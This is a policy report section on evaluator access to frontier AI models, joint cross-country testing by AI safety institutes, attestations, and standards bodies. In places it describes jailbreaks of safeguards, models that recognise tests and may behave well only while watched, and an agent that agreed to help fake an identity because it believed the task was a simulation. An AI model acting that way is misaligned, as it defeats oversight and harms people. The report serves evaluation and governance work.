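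Manushya Foundation's *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* criticizes the report on different grounds. The foundation, a civil society group, calls the report "toothless" and wants the UN Panel to name the ownership and business model of large technology companies as its central finding. The UN Panel reports that companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and it asks who captures the gains from AI but doesn't answer. It could also assess whether the pursuit of profit makes chatbots more harmful to lonely users, which researchers can study. But the foundation also demands that the UN constrain these companies, and that is a policy choice the panel's mandate leaves to governments.

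Bommasani thinks the field needs a separate way to form a consensus and proposes that NeurIPS, the AI conference, lead it. A working group would meet all year and present its conclusions at a special session. A new track would be for papers that survey scientists' views or explain why studies conflict. The conference would also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the event.

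The argument for NeurIPS is that AI researchers already respect it and go there, with over 16,000 attending in person in 2024. Bommasani would start with technical questions that laws depend on, such as which evaluations are sound and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to its risk. He answers the objection that researchers disagree too much by saying that climate scientists did too, and that people who disagree about the dangers can still agree on how to measure them.

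NeurIPS has a serious conflict of interest, though, because it depends heavily on AI industry funding, and industry figures are prominent among its attendees and leaders. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it manages conflicts in paper reviews. That may be enough for questions about test design, but it is less likely to be enough for questions whose answers determine which companies a law covers. AI researchers also have no special authority on jobs or biological weapons. Bommasani also warned that parallel attempts at consensus could fragment the field, and the UN Panel has been created since. The surveys are the part most worth keeping, because they would show how widely researchers hold a view without presenting it as settled.

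Seeking consensus tends to push out extreme possibilities. Bommasani notes that critics accuse the IPCC of favouring the expected outcomes its authors can agree on, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A panel that publishes only what everyone accepts will therefore say least about the dangers that governments would find hardest to reverse.

It makes sense for an assessment to state a consensus on what researchers have measured and to show the spread of views on what might happen next. The UN Panel could begin by anonymously polling its 40 members on a few questions, such as how likely a serious loss of control over AI is by 2030, and publishing all the answers. The poll would take each member a few minutes, and anonymity would let members answer honestly even if their governments dislike the subject.

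## Getting access to models and confidential evidence

A panel that relies on published research will miss much of the evidence about frontier models, because developers hold it privately. This evidence includes the results of their own tests, records of how people misuse their products, and models they have not released. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, only to a small group of partners. Everyone else had to rely on what people with access chose to tell them. Even once a model is on sale, researchers may need months to test it and publish a paper, and by then the company may have replaced it.

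### Five levels of access

An evaluator with access to a model may have an ordinary customer's account or may work inside the company. Evaluators can answer different questions with each kind of access.

| Level of access | What evaluators get | Questions they can answer | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product that customers use | How well do the safeguards work? How does the product behave in ordinary use? | What the model could do without safeguards |
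| Version with safeguards removed | The same model without its filters and trained refusals | What is the worst that someone could do with it? | Whether the product on sale would let them |
| Reasoning records | The text a model writes while working on a task, with a log of its actions | Did it cheat, or suspect a test? | What influenced the model but never appeared in the text |
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which with its design make up the whole working model | Is it hiding an ability? Would a little more training make it dangerous? | How the company trained it and uses it |
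| Internal documents and staff | Test results, incident reports, security plans and interviews | Did the company follow its own rules? Had the model seen the test questions in training? | Whether the documents are complete |

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable with some safeguards lifted, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Testing Fable shows how hard the safeguards are to break, while testing Mythos shows more about what a criminal could do after breaking them.

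Access to more sensitive evidence does not make up for a lack of basic access, such as being able to query the model. METR's investigators could read what OpenAI's agents had done in July, but they could not query the model behind most of them. As a result, they could reconstruct the attack but not rerun it.

Evaluators can often work with a model's weights without having a copy. The company keeps the weights on its own machines and lets evaluators send instructions, for example to retrain the model on a small set of examples or record its internal activity. This makes theft less likely, but it also lets the company watch the tests. An agreement should therefore forbid the company from training later models on the test questions.

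Evaluators also need enough attempts. If they make *n* independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, they need about 3,000 failures in a row, which is impossible if the company suspends their accounts after 50 attempts.

Even a low success rate for attacks may not be reassuring. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by another law firm, Spencer Fane, reports that in June Anthropic trained a filter that blocked one known attack in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, repeated attempts resemble one another, and the company may notice them.

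### Four ways to get access

National institutes mostly rely on voluntary agreements. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading developers have voluntarily let the UK institute test models before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the institute among the groups that spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before its launch. Voluntary agreements are quick to arrange and can cover unreleased models, but the company can stop cooperating at any time.

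The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and data. Those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also assess the risks and look for vulnerabilities. A Dutch minister set out these duties for parliament in Aerdts (2026), *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*. The European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it gives the Commission less power over an unreleased model in California. Its confidentiality rules also limit what officials could pass to an international panel.

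Private evaluators work under contracts, as METR did with OpenAI. A contract can give them more access than an institute usually gets, including interviews with staff, but the company decides what to offer. The most important clause covers publication. It should let the company ask the evaluator to remove secrets, but not criticism, and it should leave the evaluator free to tell readers that something is missing.

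An international panel could instead rely on a national institute's findings. This is the most realistic route for the UN Panel, which can't demand access and includes employees of several large technology companies. No rival developer would open its files to those employees. Fewer people would also see confidential information if one institute did the testing for everyone.

However, a national institute belongs to a government with its own interests. When Anthropic was trying to get Fable back online in June, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Spencer Fane. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the restrictions and was deciding whether to lift them. The finding may well be right, but a panel citing it should mention this connection and seek a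 second institute's opinion.

### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, whether inside or outside the United States. Spencer Fane reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check users' nationalities in that time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

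The department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, officials relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, and on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The essay questions whether this was enough, because a foreigner who sends a question to Fable gets an answer but never receives the model, so it is hard to see what Anthropic has exported. Lawfare, a national security law publication, had found the legal framework at least "facially plausible" before the letter became public. The head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

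The reason for the order was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives said in a letter that the threat was overstated. But the government had given Anthropic its evidence only verbally, and other countries had no independent report to consult. An international team with access to Fable and a few older models could have run the same tests on each and published a comparison.

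On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable was publicly available again the next day. In a letter quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government access to frontier models before release. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back but gave no criteria for doing so.

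European governments had no warning of the order. Aerdts told the Dutch parliament that the cabinet had not known about it beforehand, but expected little harm to Dutch businesses because they could use other models. Evaluators can't substitute another model, because testing it wouldn't show what Fable can do. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days.

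### The block on Britain's institute

The second interruption began with the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, published on 9 September, Jones (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had released a model without first giving it to the institute. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

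According to Stan, a senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this was US policy for every new frontier model. Yet the British institute had helped to test Fable before its launch in June, so either American testers had gone first then too, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

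The government does not seem to have used export controls this time. The reports describe a request and mention no legal basis for it. That makes the request harder to challenge than the June order, which led to a lawsuit within two weeks. A company whose best models were just offline for 18 days also has good reason to comply.

The government dropped the request on 11 October. The evidence for this is weaker than for the end of the June controls, because no official text is public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed the news to the Telegraph. The next day Reuters reported it as fact in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The change allows American companies to share models with Britain early but does not require them to.

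Both events show that evaluators can lose access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. As long as most frontier developers are American, an international body can't fully protect itself against this, but it could ask the US government for two things in advance. One is a standing export licence for named evaluators, including foreigners working in the United States. The other is a limit on how long American agencies may test a model before anyone else can. The June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing already allows up to 30 days before release, which would be a sensible maximum.

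The body should also avoid asking for weights it doesn't need. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, answering a foreigner's questions is probably not an export, but giving someone access to weights probably is. The US government would therefore have a stronger legal basis for blocking access to weights.

### Reporting a finding without its evidence

Suppose evaluators discover that a model can take control of a common type of water pump. Publishing the transcripts would teach others how to do it, but announcing only that the model is dangerous would leave a minister with no evidence to check.

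The evaluators could instead publish an *attestation*, a signed statement of what they tested and found. It should give the model version, dates, level of access, number of attempts and success rate. They should also explain what they left out and who asked them to. The pump's manufacturer and the water companies should get the full details first, and the evaluators should set a date for deciding whether to publish more.

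Readers still have to trust the people who signed. A second team, preferably from another country, should therefore read the full record and state whether it supports the finding. If only one team has seen the evidence, a panel should say so and lower its confidence in the finding. The body could also publish a *cryptographic hash* of the sealed files, a short code calculated from their contents. If someone changed the files later, they would no longer match the code. The hash would not prove that the files were complete to begin with.

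Both teams need a secure room with computers without internet access, a log of who opened which file, and a check on any notes taken out. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement similarly lets a state ask inspectors to study sensitive designs on its premises instead of taking copies, as long as the inspectors can return to them. A room at the company is the easiest to arrange, but the company could then see which files interest the investigators, so a national institute would be better for an inquiry into possible misconduct.

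Vetting staff is harder, because governments rarely accept security clearances granted by rival governments. Member states could agree on common checks of finances and employment, with penalties for leaks and a ban on joining a competing developer for a year or two. Companies could object to a particular person, but someone else should decide, so that companies can't keep out their most capable critics.

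### Objections from companies and governments

Companies fear that evaluators will reveal trade secrets about model training. This is a good reason to keep competitors' employees out of the secure room, but a weaker one to refuse access altogether, since evaluators can report that a model helps people make a weapon without describing how the company built the model.

**Leaks.** Each extra person with access is someone else a spy could bribe or hack. The worst case is theft of the weights, because nobody can get a stolen model back. Hosting the tests on the company's machines removes much of this risk. A subtler risk is distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Evaluators also ask many questions, so the company should log their questions, and the evaluators should agree never to train models on the answers.

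Attestations deal with most of the problem of dangerous details, and delaying publication can deal with some of the rest. In October, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international register of serious AI security incidents that would be made public only after a delay.

**National security.** The US government's wish to protect its own systems first is reasonable for a few weeks, because defenders need time to fix the flaws a new model finds. It becomes less reasonable with each month, since Britain's hospitals and banks use much of the same software. Chatham House argues that keeping out allies' institutes weakens the evidence that everyone, including the United States, needs in a crisis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in June about "the government picking the customers". A government picking the evaluators would be worse, because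 it could choose the ones least likely to embarrass it.

### Was the access sufficient?

Access can be sufficient for one question and useless for another, so readers should start with the claim that the evaluators make.

1. **Was it the right model?** The report should name the version and the test dates. Results for an early version may not apply to the one on sale.
2. **Did the level of access fit the claim?** A claim about what a model *cannot* do needs a version without safeguards, and preferably some retraining. A claim about a company's conduct needs documents and staff.
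3. **Could the evaluators get the model's best performance?** They need the tools, computing power and time that a determined attacker would have.
4. **Did they make enough attempts?** Compare the number of failures with the success rate they claim to rule out.
5. **Who chose the evidence?** If the company selected the records, the evaluators should say how, and whether they could ask for others at random.
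6. **Who could change the report?** Look for a statement of what the company or a government removed, and whether it affected the conclusions.
7. **Has anyone else seen the evidence?** A second team matters most when the public can't see it.
8. **Did anyone cut the work short?** If access ended early, the report should list the tests that the evaluators had planned but could not run.

Evaluators should say which of their conclusions their access supports. A week of access to Fable 5 might be enough to judge how well its filters block known attacks, but not to judge what a thief could do with the weights.

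## Testing the same model in several countries

When a foreign institute reports that a model is safe, a government has to take the result on trust. It has more reason to believe it if a second institute runs the same test and gets the same answer. Joint tests also help institutes find their own mistakes, as Singapore's did in 2024.

### How to run a joint test

Suppose several institutes want to know whether an AI agent that handles people's email will leak their bank details. They could proceed as follows.

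1. **Agree on the question.** "Is the agent safe?" is too vague to test. "How often does it send bank details to a stranger because a web page told it to?" is something they can count. They also need to decide whether they want the agent's typical behaviour or its worst.
2. **Fix the tasks and the scoring.** The institutes need the same tasks and a rule for awkward cases. For example, is it a leak if the agent sends a patient's records to a doctor with the name still on them? They should write down the rules and the planned analysis before anyone sees a result, which researchers call *preregistration*.
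3. **Control the model and its tools.** Everyone uses the same version, with the same settings, safeguards and tools. They should also record which company hosts the model, because two hosts can run what is nominally the same model with different abilities.
4. **Run the test at several sites.** Each institute starts with a few tasks to catch faults, then runs the full set several times, since a model may fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next.
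5. **Compare the results task by task.** If they differ, the institutes exchange code and records and change one thing at a time until they find the cause.
6. **Publish the results with their uncertainty.** The publication should include any difference that nobody could explain.

### The Network's three exercises

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its first reports carry its old name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members have published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later ones.

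| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed agents for fraud and leaks, two unnamed models for hacking |
| Who ran them | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and the United Kingdom, with repeat runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; United Kingdom, EU and Australia for hacking |
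| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | 699 safety prompts in English, plus translations; 40 hacking tasks and 13,000 other cybersecurity prompts | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | Ten for safety | Nine for fraud and leaks |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama the same school maths problems. The American institute recorded 96.4% correct answers, the British one 94.8% and the Singaporean one 89.9%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, so they exchanged code and records to find out why their scores differed. They found differences in how they picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much they let it write. After the corrections, Singapore's score for the same model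 was 96.2%.

On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 in the American institute's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. This time the differences came from the prompts, not from a mistake. The institutes had deliberately written different prompts, and the American team had spent longer improving its own. A basic prompt shows roughly what a casual user would get, while a carefully tuned one comes closer to showing what the model can do.

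Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, on which Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, which may have made the gap look larger.

In the second exercise, Singapore ran the safety prompts in all ten languages on one platform to avoid the pilot's problems, and the other institutes graded answers in languages they knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, especially against attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different grades, the answers differed in content in over 80% of cases.

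The automated grader, itself an AI model, was less reliable. It disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model being tested explained what the hair sample would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the answer because of this warning, but the human grader rejected it because it still helped the user invade the man's privacy.

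Local law also affected the grading. Canada's graders pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test respect for copyright in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

The United Kingdom led a separate set of cybersecurity tests. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members agreed on prompts and software at the start, which made it quicker to review the results than in the pilot.

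In its third exercise, in July 2025, the Network moved on to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed an average of about 46% of the fraud and leak tasks and the other about 23%. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, so a regulator would want separate figures for harm and incompetence.

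Grading agents was harder than grading chatbots because graders had to judge every step as well as the final answer. People disagreed about borderline cases, such as the one involving the patient's records. The two automated graders disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to UK AISI's official summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The automated graders were usually too lenient.

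For the hacking tests, three institutes changed the settings one at a time. The choice of benchmark made the most difference. Neither small changes to the prompt nor removing a single tool had a significant effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random worsened one model's performance and barely affected the other's, but the summary and the full report differ on which model did worse. Software faults also interfered with 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may be too low.

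On about half the tasks in one of the two hacking benchmarks, the same model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others. The fraud and leak results come from a single run, so a repeat could have given noticeably different scores.

The exercises involved less independent testing than the list of participants suggests. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools each time, while Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any exercise. Most other members mainly translated tasks, graded answers or analysed results. That work caught many grading errors, but when nine countries analyse one institute's run, a fault in that run can affect all nine analyses.

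The Network ran the exercises to improve its methods, not to decide whether any model was fit for release. The scores are now old, but newer agents still show a language gap. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents and found a gap of 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points across ten languages. It measured whether agents could complete tasks, not whether they behaved safely, and it relied mostly on machine translation, which may account for some of the gap.

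### When two institutes disagree

Suppose two institutes each give the same model 200 tasks. The first records 24 failures (12%) and the second records 36 (18%). A gap this size could easily be due to chance, though a newspaper might report that the model failed 50% more often in the second country.

The first step is to work out the *standard error*, which is how much the gap would typically vary if both institutes repeated the test with fresh tasks. For each site, multiply the failure rate by the success rate and divide by the number of tasks. Then add the two results and take the square root:

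standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points

About 95% of chance variation falls within 1.96 standard errors, so the *95% interval* for the gap is:

6 ± 1.96 × 3.6 ≈ −1 to 13 points

The interval includes both zero and 13 points, so the institutes can't tell from so few tasks whether their results really differ.

To find out how many they need, they must choose the *power* of the test, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference. Researchers often aim for 80%, which adds 0.84 to the 1.96 in the formula:

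tasks per site = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.82) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 550

With only 200 tasks each, the institutes would detect a true six-point gap about 40% of the time. The formula for the required number of tasks divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a three-point gap would take roughly four times as many tasks as a six-point gap.

These formulas assume that each institute drew its own sample of tasks. If both ran the same 200, they can learn more by comparing results task by task. Suppose the model failed 20 tasks at both sites, four only at the first and 16 only at the second. If the sites were equivalent, each of the 20 tasks with different results would be equally likely to have been failed at either site, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to four would occur only about 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference in failure rates narrows to about 2 to 10 percentage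 points, so the difference is probably real.

That would still not show that the model behaved differently. Suppose it failed 18% of the tasks at both sites, but the first institute's automated grader missed a third of the failures, so that institute reported 12%. Running more tasks would make this worse. With 10,000 at each site, the interval for the difference would shrink to about 5 to 7 points, and readers would be more confident in a gap that came entirely from the grader.

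Prompts can have just as large an effect, as the reading test in the pilot showed. A missing tool can make an agent look safe because it couldn't do the harmful thing without it. To find out why their results differ, each institute should first grade the other's records. If the gap disappears, the grading caused it. Otherwise, they can rerun the tasks with each other's prompts, and then with each other's tools. If they changed everything at once, the gap might close without their knowing why.

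### What the Network now recommends

The Network's July 2026 guidance is NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which takes its author's name from the Network's initials. It covers existing tests with automatic grading. Its main recommendations are:

- **Start with a purpose.** Define the ability you want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and say what you are leaving out.
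- **Choose a suitable test.** Avoid one on which all the best models score near the top. Read some of the questions, check that there are enough of them, and consider whether the model saw them in training.
- **Score every model in the same way.** Prompts may differ if you want each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.
- **Tune and test on different questions.** Use two to five questions to explore, 70–80% of the set to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Tuning on the final questions is among the most common and serious mistakes.
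- **Record the settings.** These include randomness, reasoning effort, the company hosting the model, and whether its safeguards were on.
- **Repeat the questions and check the grader.** Run each question several times, and compare the automated grades with human ones on a representative sample.
- **Start small and keep full records.** Number each version of the test code, and save the grader's records as well as the model's.
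- **Look for faults.** Read transcripts, especially of failed runs. Look for models that cheat, for instance by finding the answers online, and for hosts that run a degraded version. Report any sign that the model suspected a test.
- **Report the uncertainty.** A margin of error should accompany the score.

This advice is sensible, and much of it would have prevented problems in the pilot. However, the suggested split is awkward for small tests. If the institutes in the example kept only 20–30% of their questions for the final score, they would need about 1,800 to 2,750 questions to have 550 left. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb, so evaluators with a large set of questions can tune on a smaller share.

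The guidance leaves out many of the tests that matter most for frontier risks, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, tests of a model's tendency to behave badly, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It also does not explain how to interpret results, which is what a minister most needs. AISI reports that members will next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

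Individual members have filled some of the gaps. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to first ask which decision the test will inform, then run a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about biological weapons.

### When the model suspects a test

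A model may behave differently if it thinks someone is testing it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a frontier model it tested before release nearly always considered that it might be in an evaluation. Joint testing does little to solve this problem. If five institutes use the same artificial tasks, the model can recognise them each time, and the institutes will agree on a misleading result.

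A model that suspects it is being tested can look safer or more dangerous than it is. If it expects developers to punish bad behaviour, it may behave well until the test is over. But in the Network's third exercise, an agent agreed to create a fake identity and apply for a US Social Security number, apparently because it thought the exercise was a simulation. It added that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English-language cases in which agents seemed to know that their surroundings were not real, and some of those agents might have refused a real request.

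Evaluators can read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but a model may suspect one without writing it down. NAAIMES describes measuring this unwritten suspicion as an open research problem.

Suppose a model behaves safely in all 1,000 runs of a test, but in 900 of them it mentions that it may be in a test. The 3/*n* rule for runs without a failure would normally put the true failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If only the other 100 runs resemble real use, the upper limit rises to about 3%. Even that may be too low, because the model may have treated some of those runs as tests without mentioning it.

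The meaning of a test result therefore depends on what the evaluators were testing. A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating has the ability, even if it suspected it was being tested. A model that fails may lack the ability or may not have tried. If a model behaves safely throughout, the evaluators know that it can behave safely under those conditions, but not that it will do so in use.

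A model is less likely to suspect that it is being tested if evaluators use realistic tools and tasks based on real work. Joint testing could help if each institute wrote its own private versions of the tasks, using local websites, forms and names. Results from these private tasks would be harder to compare, so the institutes should also run a shared set. If the model behaves well on the shared tasks and badly on the private ones, it may have recognised the shared ones as tests.

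*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, covers monitoring during use and investigation after an incident, as well as tests before release. Governments will need both monitoring and investigation if models can recognise tests, because a model in use has fewer signs that its actions have no real consequences.

### Who should organise the tests

The Network relies on shared methods and voluntary cooperation, which is inexpensive and lets each institute keep its independence, but nobody has to follow the guidance or repeat anyone else's test. Members also have different needs, so a hospital regulator in Japan and a cybersecurity agency in Britain should run different tests, but they could share software and reporting rules.

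The law professor Lee Tiedrich discusses this balance in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), a guest post on the OECD's AI website that does not represent its official view. Tiedrich argues that current tests often fail to predict how AI performs in real use, and that better ones would increase trust and help policymakers decide faster. Analysis Group's *Affiliate Lee Tiedrich Charts a Path Toward Closing the AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) highlights three of the steps, which are balancing common standards with tests for particular uses, testing applications throughout their life cycle, and adapting evaluations to the different companies that build and use AI. This suggests that a joint testing body could use a common core of tasks, add local ones, and repeat the core after every major update.

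**Mutual recognition** would go further than shared methods, because governments would accept one another's results. OECD countries already do this for chemical safety studies that follow agreed test methods and laboratory practices. For AI models, it would spare developers from repeating the same test in each country and let institutes specialise. But it only works if institutes can show that they are competent. For example, each institute could test a reference model with known faults every year and lose recognition if it missed too many. Relying on a single institute would also be risky, because it might lose access to new models, as Britain's did for a few weeks in 2026.

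A central laboratory could more easily keep its methods consistent and protect secret material, and countries without the money for an institute could share its computers and staff. But its mistakes would be harder to catch. If Singapore had been the only institute to test Llama in 2024, the Network might still believe that the model got 89.9% of the maths problems right. The host government could also put pressure on the laboratory or block its access to models.

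**A consortium** would bring developers and outside evaluators into one organisation. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed one in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), when only a handful of outside groups were evaluating frontier models. They worried that these groups focused on extreme dangers and neglected other risks to society, that evaluators had trouble sharing what they knew, and that competition might lower standards. Their consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most, assign them to accredited evaluators, and help coordinate the response to a dangerous result.

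A consortium could also reduce the number of agreements to negotiate. If ten evaluators each need an agreement with each of five developers, they need 50 in total, whereas a consortium would need only 15, one with each member. But the consortium would depend on developers' membership, and possibly their fees, while testing their products. Developers should therefore have no vote on which evaluator tests their models, how it scores them or whether it publishes the results.

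The Network already does some of the work proposed in 2023, but it does not assign evaluations or accredit evaluators. It could start by having institutes accept each other's results on routine tests, and require a second institute to repeat any test whose result might lead governments to restrict a model. The second institute should run the model itself, since checking the first institute's grading would not reveal a fault in how the test was run.

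## Turning test methods into agreed standards

No international organisation has yet adopted a formal standard for testing whether a frontier model has dangerous abilities. Developers mostly decide for themselves which tests to run and which scores are cause for concern, and the Network's guidance is voluntary. Several organisations could turn such guidance into a standard, but those with more members tend to work more slowly.

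### How the joint committee writes a standard

SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, is the main place where countries vote on formal AI standards. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members and 26 observers, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024). It had published 31 standards, on subjects such as terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI. An auditor can certify that a company has a process for assessing risks, but the standard does not limit the capabilities of the company's models.

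A single rulebook for all ISO and IEC committees took effect on 5 October 2026. Under the procedures in ISO/IEC (2026), a standard can go through seven stages:

1. **Preliminary.** Members explore an idea, which lapses after 24 months if nobody has formally proposed a project.
2. **Proposal.** National standards bodies vote for 8 to 12 weeks on whether to start.
3. **Preparatory.** A working group of experts writes a draft. They are supposed to give technical advice, not defend national interests.
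4. **Committee.** National bodies comment on the draft, and the committee looks for a version that nobody strongly opposes.
5. **Enquiry.** National bodies vote on the draft standard and can attach comments.
6. **Approval.** They vote on the final text.
7. **Publication.** ISO and IEC release the standard, usually for a fee.

A standard usually takes about three years to develop. A May circular from ISO (2026) gives projects 36 months to reach approval, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. Projects that miss the final deadline are cancelled. A project that used all the time allowed, including the preliminary stage, would take about six years.

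If the length of task that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow between 35-fold and about 500-fold in those 36 months. An SC 42 standard should therefore specify how evaluators run and report a test, and leave the tasks to a separate list that can be updated independently. The new rulebook's procedures for keeping a standard as a database could suit such a list.

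SC 42 also has faster procedures. It can publish a technical specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard but has less standing. An organisation that ISO and IEC recognise can also submit a finished document, so SC 42 wouldn't have to redraft the Network's guidance from scratch.

### A majority that loses

A draft passes the enquiry vote if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Other national bodies can also vote, but their votes count only towards the one-quarter limit. ISO's circular does not list these thresholds among its 20 main changes, and under a July bulletin from ISO (2026), drafts still need approval from 75% of the national bodies that vote.

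Suppose SC 42 votes on a draft standard for testing hacking skills:

| | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 24 | 9 | 73% for, so it passes the first test |
| Other national bodies | 4 | 3 | |
| All votes | 28 | 12 | 30% against, so it fails the second test |

The draft fails even though 70% of the voters supported it, because 12 of the 40 votes cast were against it and the limit was ten. Its supporters could still win a second vote if two opponents changed sides or three abstained, since abstentions don't count. Votes against count only if they come with technical reasons, but a government with a political objection can usually find a technical reason to give.

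The rule protects a sizeable minority, which makes the standards that pass easier to accept. It also lets a dozen countries hold up a test that every frontier developer's home government wants.

### Faster routes and firmer ones

| Route | Speed | Who takes part | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | About three years | One national body per country | Voluntary, but with special status in trade law |
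| European standards bodies | Several years | European national bodies, with some outside groups | Following an officially cited standard counts as evidence of obeying EU law |
| EU code of practice | About ten months | Independent experts, with comments from about 1,000 participants | Voluntary to sign, but tied to binding duties |
| NIST and its AI centre | Months to two years | Anyone can comment, and the US government decides | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
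| ITU | Months once a text is ready | Governments, with companies as paying members | Voluntary |
| OECD reporting framework | Already running | Any developer that wants to report | None |
| National institutes | Months to two years | The Network's ten members | None |
| Companies together | Weeks to months | Companies that join | Whatever they promise each other |

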